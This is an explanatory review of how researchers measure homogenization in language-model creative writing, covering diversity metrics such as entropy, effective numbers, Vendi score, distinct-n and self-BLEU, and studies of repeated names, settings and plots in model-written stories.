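# Measuring homogenization in AI creative writing across samples, prompts and users

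## What is compared when creative writing is called homogeneous

In research on AI and writing, homogenization is a fall in the variety of a collection of texts compared with some reference collection. The AI is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of it and that companies then train further to serve as an assistant. Current models can write a competent story, poem or metaphor on request. Since about 2023, researchers have collected many such outputs, along with texts that people wrote with a model's help, and asked whether the collection is less varied than one that people would have produced without a model. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) found a small but statistically significant effect in that direction in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies of people creating with AI.

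"Homogeneous" can refer to several different measurements. A collection of texts can be homogeneous by one and varied by another, so to interpret a result, a reader needs to know which texts the researchers compared, and with what.

### Sameness in a pool of ten

Homogeneity describes a group of texts, so a single metaphor such as "time is a river" can be apt or tired but not homogeneous. Researchers call the group a pool, meaning all the outputs they measure together, whether people or models wrote them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a pool is homogeneous only in relation to some other distribution of texts.

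Suppose there are two pools of ten metaphors for time. In pool A, eight metaphors compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a fire. In pool B, each metaphor uses a different image. A panel rates all twenty metaphors 8 out of 10, so both pools have a mean rating of 8. More careful raters would not reveal the repetition in pool A, because each rating concerns a single metaphor and repetition shows only when metaphors are compared.

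A count of kinds does separate the pools, once it allows for how unevenly the metaphors fall among the kinds. The usual starting point is Shannon entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the pool that belongs to kind i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every text is of one kind, and it grows as the texts spread over more kinds and spread more evenly. In pool A the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives H = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639. In pool B, ten shares of 0.1 give H = 2.303. These units are awkward to read, so ecologists take the exponential:

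effective number = e^H

The result, called the effective number, is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. It is about 1.9 for pool A and exactly 10 for pool B. If two pools have no kinds in common but the same pattern of shares, merging them doubles the effective number. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, calls this the replication principle. Entropy does not double, so pool B's entropy of 2.303 against pool A's 0.639 does not mean that pool B is between three and four times as diverse. The effective number cannot exceed the number of texts, which is a reason to compare pools of equal size.

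Pool A is invented, but real pools come close to it. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number was 1.86. Another 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Counting all of those metaphors too raised the effective number to 6.23. Both figures are correct, but the second includes variety within single answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) draws this distinction more generally, between diversity across responses and several perspectives within one response. The effective number also depends on the labels. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would lower it, and splitting the river answers by their claims about time would raise it.

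### From one prompt to many users

The ten metaphors in pool A could have come from several places, and what they show depends on which.

When a model answers the same prompt, the user's written request, ten times, the answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Each answer is a sample, and the variety among samples for one prompt is within-prompt diversity. A writer sees this kind of variety, or the lack of it, when asking repeatedly for another opening line. Across-prompt diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts. It is lower when, for example, a story about a lighthouse and a story about a divorce both end with a reconciliation at dawn. A model might have high within-prompt diversity but low across-prompt diversity if it offers the same ten distinct plots for every request.

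Other studies compare models from different companies. Each model might repeat an image of its own that the others don't use, or all of them might produce the same varied range of work. Still other studies compare users and measure cross-user similarity, which is how alike different people's finished works are when they brainstormed or edited with a model. De Rooij and Biskjaer define homogenization at this level, as reduced diversity of meanings across users, and note that it may occur even while each individual's creativity improves. Human writing for the same task serves mainly as a reference for all these comparisons.

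Whether sameness is a fault depends on the task. Dhingra gives the example of asking for the capital of France, where any variation in the answer is an error. In fiction and brainstorming, people want variation, so sameness in a model's output counts as a failure.

### Distance between texts

Counting kinds requires somebody to say what the kinds are, which is manageable for metaphors and much harder for stories. Many researchers avoid the problem with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine similarity of texts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

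cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For a pool of n texts, the average over all pairs is the mean pairwise similarity:

s̄ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

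Some researchers instead measure how close each text is to the pool's centroid, the average of all its texts' embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine similarity to the centroid is the square root of the mean pairwise similarity, when that mean includes each text's similarity to itself. A pairwise figure of 0.49 and a centroid figure of 0.70 can therefore describe the same pool, so the two kinds of figures are not directly comparable.

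Averages of this kind also make large differences look small. Suppose two river metaphors have a similarity of 0.9 and two different images have a similarity of 0.7. The second figure is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for different ideas in answer to one prompt. In pool A, 28 of the 45 pairs are pairs of river metaphors, so the mean is 0.82. The mean of pool B is 0.70, only 0.12 lower, although the pools' effective numbers differ fivefold.

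In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) object to average similarity partly because it becomes less sensitive as the number of kinds grows. They propose replacing it with the Vendi score, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n. Here K is the n-by-n table of similarities, and the eigenvalues show how the pool's content is divided among independent directions. The Vendi score can also be read as an effective number. If repeated images are scored as 1 and different images as 0, it is 1.9 for pool A and 10 for pool B. If every pair in pool B is instead scored as 0.7, pool B's Vendi score is only about 3.2.

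Which of these numbers to prefer depends on what one means by diversity, which covers at least three properties. Variety is how many kinds there are, balance is how evenly the texts are spread among them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. Pool A has three kinds and poor balance. The effective number combines variety and balance but not disparity, so ten images of moving water (a river, a brook, a tide and so on) would score 10, the same as ten unrelated images. Mean pairwise similarity would distinguish those two pools, but it mixes all three properties into one figure.

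Comparing stories in pairs can also miss differences between sets. van Dam shows this with words and letters, but it applies to stories as well. Suppose two sets each contain three stories, with three motifs per story. In the first set, all three stories share only a storm. In the second, the first and second stories share a storm, the second and third a lost letter, and the first and third a funeral. Any two stories in either set have five different motifs between them and share one, so every measure built on pairs gives the two sets the same score, even though the first set contains seven different motifs and the second contains six.

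Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures. They built pools of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two fixed, and checked whether each measure ranked the pools correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier work, did well on simulated data. On sentences from Wikipedia, its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half, and several alternatives, including the Vendi score, did better. No measure was sensitive to only one component. A reported rise in similarity is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether some kinds disappeared, one kind became dominant, or the kinds became more alike.

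### Ten users with two ideas each

In a second invented case, ten people each ask a model for two story ideas. In the first version, everyone receives the same two ideas, a haunted lighthouse and a stolen violin. In the second, each person receives a single idea twice, and no two people receive the same one. The effective numbers for the two versions are as follows.

| | Within one user | Between users | Whole pool of 20 |
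|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same two ideas | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Each user gets one private idea twice | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A new tool that moved users from the second version to the first would give each of them two ideas to choose from instead of one, but it would cut the variety of the whole pool by four fifths. Users asked about the tool might well report an improvement.

Ecologists know the problem from forests, where every plot may hold the same fifty species or each plot a single species of its own. They call the average diversity within a plot alpha, the difference between plots beta, and the diversity of the whole forest gamma. The three columns of the table are alpha, beta and gamma, with users in place of plots. To get alpha for groups of equal size, one averages the entropies of the groups and then takes the exponential. Gamma, in the definition of Jost (2007), in *Partitioning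 diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, is the diversity measure applied to the pooled communities. With effective numbers the three fit together by multiplication:

gamma = alpha × beta

Beta is then the number of groups with nothing in common that would account for the pool. It is one in the first version and ten in the second.

When diversity is measured by average distance, the within-group and between-group parts add instead of multiplying. Schaeffer and colleagues treat models as the groups and use Rao's quadratic entropy, which is the average distance over all pairs, including each text with itself. If identical ideas are at distance 0 and different ones at distance 1, the first version has 0.5 within users and 0 between them, for a total of 0.5. The second has 0 within and 0.9 between, for a total of 0.9. The order matches the table, but the fivefold difference has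 again shrunk. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the total doesn't show how to fix the problem. If each model repeats itself, each needs to become more varied. If the models are individually varied but all cover the same region, making each one more varied may not help, and users need models that differ from each other.

In practice, similarity among one person's ideas and similarity across people can change differently. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had people brainstorm with both ChatGPT and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists. With ChatGPT, each person's ideas covered about 27% more categories and were not detectably more alike, but ideas from different people were more alike (p = 0.038). The same people produced both results, but the analysis included only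 33 of them, so the group result is modest evidence.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found in its experiments that people who had earlier seen a model's list of strategies produced ideas that were more alike, both within each person and across the group, even after the help had stopped.

### Three things that "collapse toward a middle" can mean

People who worry about AI writing often say that it collapses toward a middle. They may mean that the texts vary less, that the typical text has changed, or that the most unusual texts have disappeared. Any one of these can happen with little sign of the others.

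The endings of a set of human stories, scored from 0 (bleak) to 10 (happy), might range from 2 to 8 and average 5. If a model's endings also average 5 but range only from 4 to 6, they are less varied than the human ones. If they range from 4 to 10 and average 7, they are as varied as the human ones but happier on average. A measure of similarity among the model's endings could miss that shift entirely. A narrow set of endings can also be centered far from the human average.

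*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) tests separately for a change in the essays' mean quality score (center) and a fall in the variance of each structural feature (spread). In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) measured spread by calculating each metaphor's similarity to the centroid of the other metaphors that people wrote on the same topic under the same condition. For native English speakers, the mean similarity was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 when a model supplied ideas. Because each condition has its own centroid, the rise is evidence of less spread but doesn't show how far apart the two centers are.

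Loss of the edge is the easiest of the three to overlook. For example, a set of 100 stories might have 90 divided evenly among nine stock plots and 10 that each have a plot found nowhere else. If ten stories with a tenth stock plot replace those 10, every unusual story is gone and the number of plots drops from 19 to 10. But the effective number of plots falls only from 12.6 to 10, and the share of pairs with the same plot rises only from 8.2% to 9.1%. Averages over pairs barely change when rare texts disappear, because there are few of them. Coverage, the share of human responses that have at least one model output close to them, is a better measure of losses at the edge.

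### What the pool is compared with

A mean similarity of 0.8 cannot be interpreted on its own. If ten people each write a one-sentence metaphor about time, their sentences will share a topic, an approximate length and probably a language, so the sentences' embeddings will be close even if nobody copied anyone. A study therefore needs a null, the similarity to expect if the claimed effect were absent, but researchers disagree about the right null for answers to a single prompt.

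A human baseline is the same measurement on texts that people wrote for the same task. Unlike a null, it shows whether the model's pool is narrower than the writing it might replace. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to Heraclitus. A pool full of river metaphors is equally consistent with models having collapsed and with models faithfully reproducing a human habit. People will also mostly give the same answer when completing the phrase "as busy as a". If eight people in ten compared time to a river, as in pool A, the pool would show no homogenization relative to the human baseline.

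What a result means also depends on the baseline. Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a deck of cards and found that people's ideas were more similar when they used ChatGPT. A comparison with people who had no aid would measure something different. Human baselines have also become harder to collect. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers on three prompts, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and they did not use the pilot as a baseline.

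## Repeated words and repeated plots in stories written on request

One simple way to look for sameness in fiction is to ask a model for a story thousands of times, with no other instructions. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) did this with four small models: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5.4-Mini from OpenAI, and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of five phrasings, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". More than half of the 20,000 stories featured a lighthouse.

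Some users had noticed the pattern before then. According to 404 Media (2026), the software engineer Daniel May found that people began searching Google for "Elias Thorne", a recurring character in chatbots' stories, only in late 2025.

### Eleven words in 88% of the stories

To find out which words recurred, Hamilton and Mimno had another model extract the first names, settings and professions from each story, and they checked that each extracted phrase appeared there. They split the phrases into single words, so that "lighthouse keeper" became "lighthouse" and "keeper". For each story, they kept only the one name, one setting and one profession that were most common across the whole collection. They dropped incoherent words and words that fewer than half of the models used, which left 663. They then used changepoint analysis, which looks for abrupt shifts in a series of numbers, to cut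 the list to a core of eleven words that covered most of the stories: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and the setting lighthouse.

At least one of the eleven words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

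A high share is unsurprising, since Hamilton and Mimno picked the words for being common in these stories. The words' rarity in human fiction is stronger evidence. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in CONLIT, a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels with about 287 million words. It occurs 2,428 times per million in the generated stories, about 900 times as often. Rates per million words for some of the words are as follows.

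| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo | Human novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 7.2 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| baker | 0 | 36 | 299 | 66 | 20 |

Each name appears mostly in one model's stories: Elias in Gemini's, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. The 26.5% figure for Elias therefore averages over one model that uses the name very often and another that almost never does. Only the lighthouse and its keeper are very common in all four models' stories. The excess is much smaller for ordinary professions. For example, "baker" is about eight times as common across all the generated stories as in the novels.

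The share of stories that contain a word is a more reliable measure than the word's rate per million words, which counts every mention. A short story about Elias mentions his name about six times. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the eleven words in 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. Only 235 of those stories mention a lighthouse, and 50 mention an Elias. The story counts for all eleven words add up to 1.4% of the total, so at most 1.4% of the stories contain any of them, even though they are about as long as the models' stories.

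This is not quite a matched human baseline, because the people on Reddit were responding to many different ideas, while the models all had the same request. People told only to "write a story" might also cluster around a few characters and places, although it seems very unlikely that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

The models might use the river metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected because they imitate an old human habit, but imitation can't explain why their stories converge on lighthouse keepers, whom human authors rarely write about. Their stories therefore cover a narrow range without being typical of human fiction.

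### Under 4% of the training stories

Because OLMo's training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the pattern. The pattern hardly appears in the pretraining text. Even in the part that a classifier labeled as fiction, "Elara" occurs about once per million words.

They then searched the data for post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Of the 78,958 stories there, 3,053 (under 4%) contain one of the eleven words. "Elias" occurs 52.7 times per million words in these stories and "Elara" 108 times. Both rates are far above those in novels, but OLMo uses "Elias" about 17 times as often as the post-training stories do, and "Elara" about 61 times as often. So the post-training data contains a little of the pattern, and something in the training greatly amplifies it.

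The cause of the amplification is still unknown. The words are more concentrated in the later stages of post-training, where the model learns from preferences and rewards. In the last stage, 10.9% of the stories contain one, compared with 3.0% in the first. Hamilton and Mimno think that other companies probably used the same preference data, which could explain why lighthouses appear in stories by models from four developers. They also noticed that many of the other post-training stories involve adult content or copyrighted characters, and they speculate, without having tested it, that training steers models toward the safest stories. This would explain why the favored story is harmless, but not why it includes a lighthouse.

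### Distinct-n, self-BLEU and compression

Tracking eleven chosen words works only when somebody knows which words to track. For that reason, researchers more often use general measures of repetition that need no list. Three common ones can be tried out on two pairs of sentences:

- First pair: "The keeper lit the lamp" and "The keeper lit the stove".
- Second pair: "The keeper lit the lamp" and "A watchman kindled his lantern".

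The first pair of sentences share most of their words but describe different events, while the second pair describe nearly the same event in different words.

The oldest of the three measures, distinct-n, comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They were working on chatbots that answered "I don't know" to almost any question. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

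distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of words

The first pair has five different words out of ten and five different two-word runs, so distinct-1 and distinct-2 are both 0.5. For the second pair, they are 0.9 and 0.8.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed self-BLEU. It adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a program's translation with reference translations. Self-BLEU treats each text in a pool as the translation and all the others as the references. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula as

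self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, S without s), summed over all texts s in the pool S

BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of a text's n-grams that also occur in the references, usually for n from 1 to 4, with a penalty for texts shorter than the references. If only single words and two-word runs are counted, each sentence in the first pair shares 4 of its 5 words and 3 of its 4 runs with the other, so each sentence's BLEU and the pair's self-BLEU are both √(0.8 × 0.75) = 0.77. The second pair scores 0 because its sentences share no words. A higher self-BLEU means less diversity, the opposite of distinct-n.

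The compression ratio relies on an ordinary file compressor such as gzip, which replaces a string that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier place. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) defines it as

compression ratio = size of the combined texts / size after compression

With a line break between its sentences, the first pair has 48 characters, and its second sentence begins by repeating 19 of them. If a pointer takes up as much room as three characters, the pair shrinks to 32 characters and the ratio is 1.5. In the second pair there is hardly anything to replace, so the ratio stays close to 1. (Real compressed files also have a fixed overhead, so the measure makes sense only for long collections.)

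The second pair therefore scores as more diverse on all three measures, although a reader would say its sentences tell the same story. Li and colleagues ran into this problem early, when they added a technique for increasing variety to their chatbot. Its words became more varied but its meanings did not, so "I haven't a clue" might replace "I don't know".

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, tested how well several automatic measures detect repeated plots. Four people judged whether the plot of one passage recurred in another, for 20 pairs of passages, and the researchers correlated the average judgments with each measure. Among the lexical measures, the correlation was 0.07 for the compression ratio, 0.23 for a relative of distinct-n and 0.33 for self-BLEU. It was 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.85 for GPT-4, which was asked the same question as the people. Twenty pairs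 are too few to rank the weaker measures against each other, but none of the three lexical measures looks like a usable substitute for reading the passages.

These measures can also miss repeated words if the words are a small part of the text. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and measured how often names recurred. If name i belongs to cᵢ of the N named characters, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is

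Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The chance that two characters shared a name averaged 7.3%, about the same as if every name were drawn at random from a list of 14. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register. The best remedy the researchers tried lowered the chance of a shared name by 95%, to 0.4%. Distinct-2 stayed within 0.008 of its original value, so someone relying on it would have missed both the repetition and the improvement.

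Text length also distorts diversity scores. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that the longer a text is, the less likely its next word is to be new. The 20,000 lighthouse stories contain 12.8 million words. Even if they used 50,000 different words, distinct-1 would be only 0.004, and a random half of the stories would score nearly twice as high without being any more varied. The compression ratio has the same weakness. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, while summaries of about 52 words had a ratio of 2.28. People wrote both, and the difference probably has more to do with length than with repetition.

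Self-BLEU depends less on length, but it tends to rise with the number of texts, because a phrase counts as repeated if any of the other texts contains it. It is also slow, since comparing each of 20,000 stories with every other would take about 400 million comparisons. One crude remedy for differences in length is to cut every text to the length of the shortest. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* did this with news summaries and found that the models' summaries were less diverse than the human ones by both self-BLEU and compression ratio. Cutting stories, however, removes their endings, which may contain much of the sameness.

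### Five phrasings of one request

Any of these measures can be applied to answers to the same prompt or to answers to different prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, wrote the distinction down in a form that later work has often followed. Let D be any measure of diversity, let Oᵢ be the set of answers to prompt i, and let oᵢ be the first answer in that set. With N prompts,

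per-input diversity = (1/N) × Σ D(Oᵢ)

across-input diversity = D({o₁, o₂, …, o_N})

Within-prompt diversity measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Across-prompt diversity compares one answer to each prompt, and is normally higher because different prompts call for different answers. Low across-prompt diversity is therefore a worse sign than low within-prompt diversity, since it means the model writes much the same thing whatever the user asks for.

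Kirk and colleagues had models from 2023 write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. Compared with training on example answers alone, reinforcement learning from human feedback (post-training that rewards the answers people prefer) greatly reduced diversity among summaries of the same post, but only slightly reduced diversity across summaries of different posts. These results came from two measures, distinct n-grams corrected for length and embedding similarity. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. The researchers saw no clear differences on a second task with longer answers, and suspected that their measures were unsuited to long texts.

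The lighthouse study has very little to do with across-input diversity. "Write a story" and "Please tell a story" are worded differently but make the same request, so all 5,000 stories from one model are in effect samples for a single prompt. The lighthouse appears with both "write" and "tell", which shows only that it doesn't depend on the exact wording. Hamilton and Mimno mention that more complex prompts led to similar behavior but give no figures. A user who asks for a story about a divorce in Chicago might never get a lighthouse keeper. Finding out whether such stories are alike in other ways requires comparing their plots.

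### Which of two stories is closer to a third

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by asking a judge to read a reference story and two candidates, then decide which candidate is closer to the reference. Human judges had instructions to consider theme, the course of events and the outcome, and to disregard names, settings and style. Under these instructions, a lighthouse story and a spaceship story with the same plot would count as similar, but two stories that share only a lighthouse would not. Choosing between two candidates is easier than rating similarity on a scale, and nobody has to decide in advance what counts as the same plot.

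The stories came from 44 prompts on r/WritingPrompts. For each prompt, the researchers chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. Their authors posted them within 15 minutes of each other, which made it less likely that one had read the other's story first. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt. Four were leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Three were mid-sized open models, and three were versions of a small OLMo model from successive stages of post-training.

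Two people judged each of 100 sets of three stories, and they agreed 86% of the time. When the reference was a model's story and the candidates were a human story and one by a different model, the judges chose the model-written candidate 91% of the time. When that candidate came from the same model as the reference, they chose it every time, though there were only seven such sets.

When the reference story was human and the candidates were one human story and one model story, the judges picked the model's story in 8 of 11 sets (73%). This is weak evidence that human stories resemble a model's stories more than they resemble each other, because a split at least that uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time if both candidates were equally likely to be picked.

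Thennal D K and Hatzel judged larger numbers of stories automatically. In one method, GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and the candidate whose summary had the higher cosine similarity to the reference's summary won. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other. Over 53,240 sets of stories, when the reference came from a model, a human story won against a model's story only 9% to 17% of the time, and another story from the same model usually won 80% to 90% of its comparisons. When the reference was human, another human story won only 31% of the time, which supports the result from the 11 sets.

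In a second method, the researchers used GPT-5 as a judge to compare the stories directly and counted only its most confident decisions. When the reference story was human and the competing story came from a leading model, the other human story won 7% of the time. It won 22% of the time against the mid-sized models and 50% against the small OLMo models.

Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that as models get larger and go through more post-training, they converge on a generic "mean" narrative. If human stories are scattered in all directions around a center, the average squared distance between two of them is twice that between one of them and the center. A model that always writes the central story would therefore come closer to a human reference story than most other human stories do, as the leading models do. The small OLMo models also write stories that are alike, but these lie away from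 the human ones, so they are no closer to a human reference than another human story is.

The two studies measured different features, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the lighthouse study, where the models converged on something unusual. The lighthouse is a setting and Elias is a name, and the judges were told to ignore settings and names. A story can have a very ordinary plot and an odd choice of hero. The prompts also differ. When a prompt gives a specific idea for a story, the "mean" is the center of what people wrote in response to that idea, perhaps its most obvious development, which may not be the center of human fiction in general.

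The "mean" itself warrants caution. GPT-5 was involved in all of the automatic judging and may detect similarities among models' stories that people would not. Models also have difficulty identifying the parts of a plot. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on identifying plot functions in Chinese web fiction, and the best had an accuracy of 0.364. Popular Reddit stories may also be unusually varied, since readers there might reward an unexpected take on a prompt.

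Thennal D K and Hatzel also ran a test in which all three stories came from different prompts, which is much closer to across-prompt diversity than five ways of asking for a story. Human stories did better, winning up to 32% of the time against a model's story when a model had also written the reference story. They still lost most comparisons, so some of the resemblance among models' stories doesn't depend on the prompt.

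### How often a plot element comes back

Comparing whole stories shows that they are alike but not which parts are alike. Xu and colleagues had earlier developed a method for finding repetition within the plot. Their opening example is a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. The researchers gave GPT-4 the beginning and had it write 100 continuations, none of which resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 of the continuations mentioned a bakery.

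To turn this into a number, which they call the Sui Generis score, they cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment j, a model reads the story up to that point and writes 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checks whether the plot of a later segment i, or something like it, occurs in each one. The share of continuations in which it does is the echo rate, p(i, j). The score for segment i is a weighted average over all the earlier points in the story:

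SG(i) = −Σ λʲ ln p(i, j) / Σ λʲ, summed over j from 1 to i − 1, with λ = 0.9

Because λ is less than 1, echoes from early in the story count for more. The detective's visit to the laboratory is more predictable if a model generates it from the first paragraph alone than if the model needs nine tenths of the story. Unusual plot elements score higher. An element that occurs in half of the continuations contributes 0.69, and one that occurs in only one of 20 contributes 3.0.

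Xu and colleagues scored 50 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, 50 of Wikipedia's plot summaries of television episodes, and stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings. The human texts scored significantly higher in both sets. The two models' stories also resembled each other. When GPT-4 instead of LLaMA-3 wrote the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 and 1.6 points in the two sets, while the gap between LLaMA-3 and people was more than 6 points. Across 159 segments of LLaMA-3's stories, the scores correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four readers found each segment.

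The size of these gaps is hard to interpret. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so an element with no echoes needs a substitute value. The highest scores in a published example are 13.82, which is −ln of one in a million, so the researchers seem to have replaced zero with that number. With 20 continuations, an element contributes 3.0 if it comes back once and 13.82 if it never does. The average score therefore mostly reflects how many elements never came back, and the gap in points depends on an arbitrary constant. The score also depends on the number of continuations. The researchers built one story by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring of 100 possible next segments. It matched human scores when checked against 20 continuations, but with 100 it fell 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

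The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because human and model stories are both compared with stories by models. A high score for a human story therefore means that models rarely come up with its plot, but doesn't show how often other people would. Thennal D K and Hatzel fill this gap by comparing human stories with each other.

### Asking for something different

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that telling models to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition overall. Repetition got slightly worse in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was within the range of chance. Forbidding each model's 20 most common names did reduce repetition, but the models then favored other names. Google's Gemma 3, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The names also became stranger. In the English stories, the share of names that appear in US birth records fell from 52% to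 20%.

Thennal D K and Hatzel ran a more demanding version with plots. The models in a group took turns writing, and each received all the earlier stories for the prompt, including those by other models, with instructions to make the next one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

Changing how a model picks its words also had little effect. The researchers varied the temperature of the small OLMo models, which controls how readily a model chooses less likely words, and a setting called top-p, which controls how many unlikely words it can consider. Top-p had no consistent effect. When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, a model's own stories won 77% of the time instead of 99% for the version with the least post-training, but the rate barely changed for the other two. The test may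 understate the effect of temperature because these rates are relative. If every model in a group becomes more varied at once, a model's stories can still win against the others as often as before. These experiments also used the researchers' least accurate judge, which agreed with people 77% of the time.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues nearly eliminated repeated names by keeping a record of them outside the model. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters and then proposes five sets of names. A separate program counts the names in all the stories so far and rejects any set containing a name that is already too common. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't do this itself because it has no record of using Elara in other stories. The method relies on names being easy to count and to replace without changing anything else in the story, which is not true of plots.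 A variant of the method lowered the average cosine similarity between stories by only 0.013, which the researchers do not treat as evidence that the plots had become more varied.

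## Average similarity of answers to one prompt: the Artificial Hivemind study and its critics

Judging plots is slow and works only for texts that have them. Researchers can compute embedding similarity for any text with very little compute, so it is convenient for comparing many models on many kinds of requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used it to compare more than 70 models on requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT. They concluded that models repeat both themselves and each other. Schaeffer and colleagues collected their time metaphors to check that conclusion, and they dispute much of the evidence for it.

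### A hundred requests and fifty answers to each

The requests come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short, harmless requests in English and used the model GPT-4o to select those that allowed several valid answers. That left 26,070 open-ended requests, which they published as Infinity-Chat along with 31,250 human judgments of models' answers. GPT-4o classed 58% of the requests as creative content.

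"Artificial Hivemind" measured similarity on 100 of these requests. Some call for imagination, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" or a request for a one-paragraph story about a boy running on a beach. Others leave much less room, such as requests for another way to say "Fingers crossed that everything goes well" or for the name of an optimization technique used in machine learning. Three people checked each request, and a majority of the three considered the request open-ended in 89% of cases. In 19% of the individual ratings, however, the rater thought that fewer than three reasonable answers existed. The results therefore describe short everyday writing, only some of which is creative.

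Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to calculate the average pairwise similarity of each set of 50 answers. For the 25 models in the main text, that average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of combinations of model and prompt.

Those 25 are mostly the largest or strongest models of their families. Across all the models tested, the share was about 70%. It was 88% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 20% for the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2. Less capable models often gave more varied answers, which fits what Thennal D K and Hatzel found with stories.

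Jiang and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt from different models. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 for the pairs of models in the main text, and was highest between the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. Two models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Both were Qwen models from Alibaba, so the match is weak evidence of convergence between companies. A better example is that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases.

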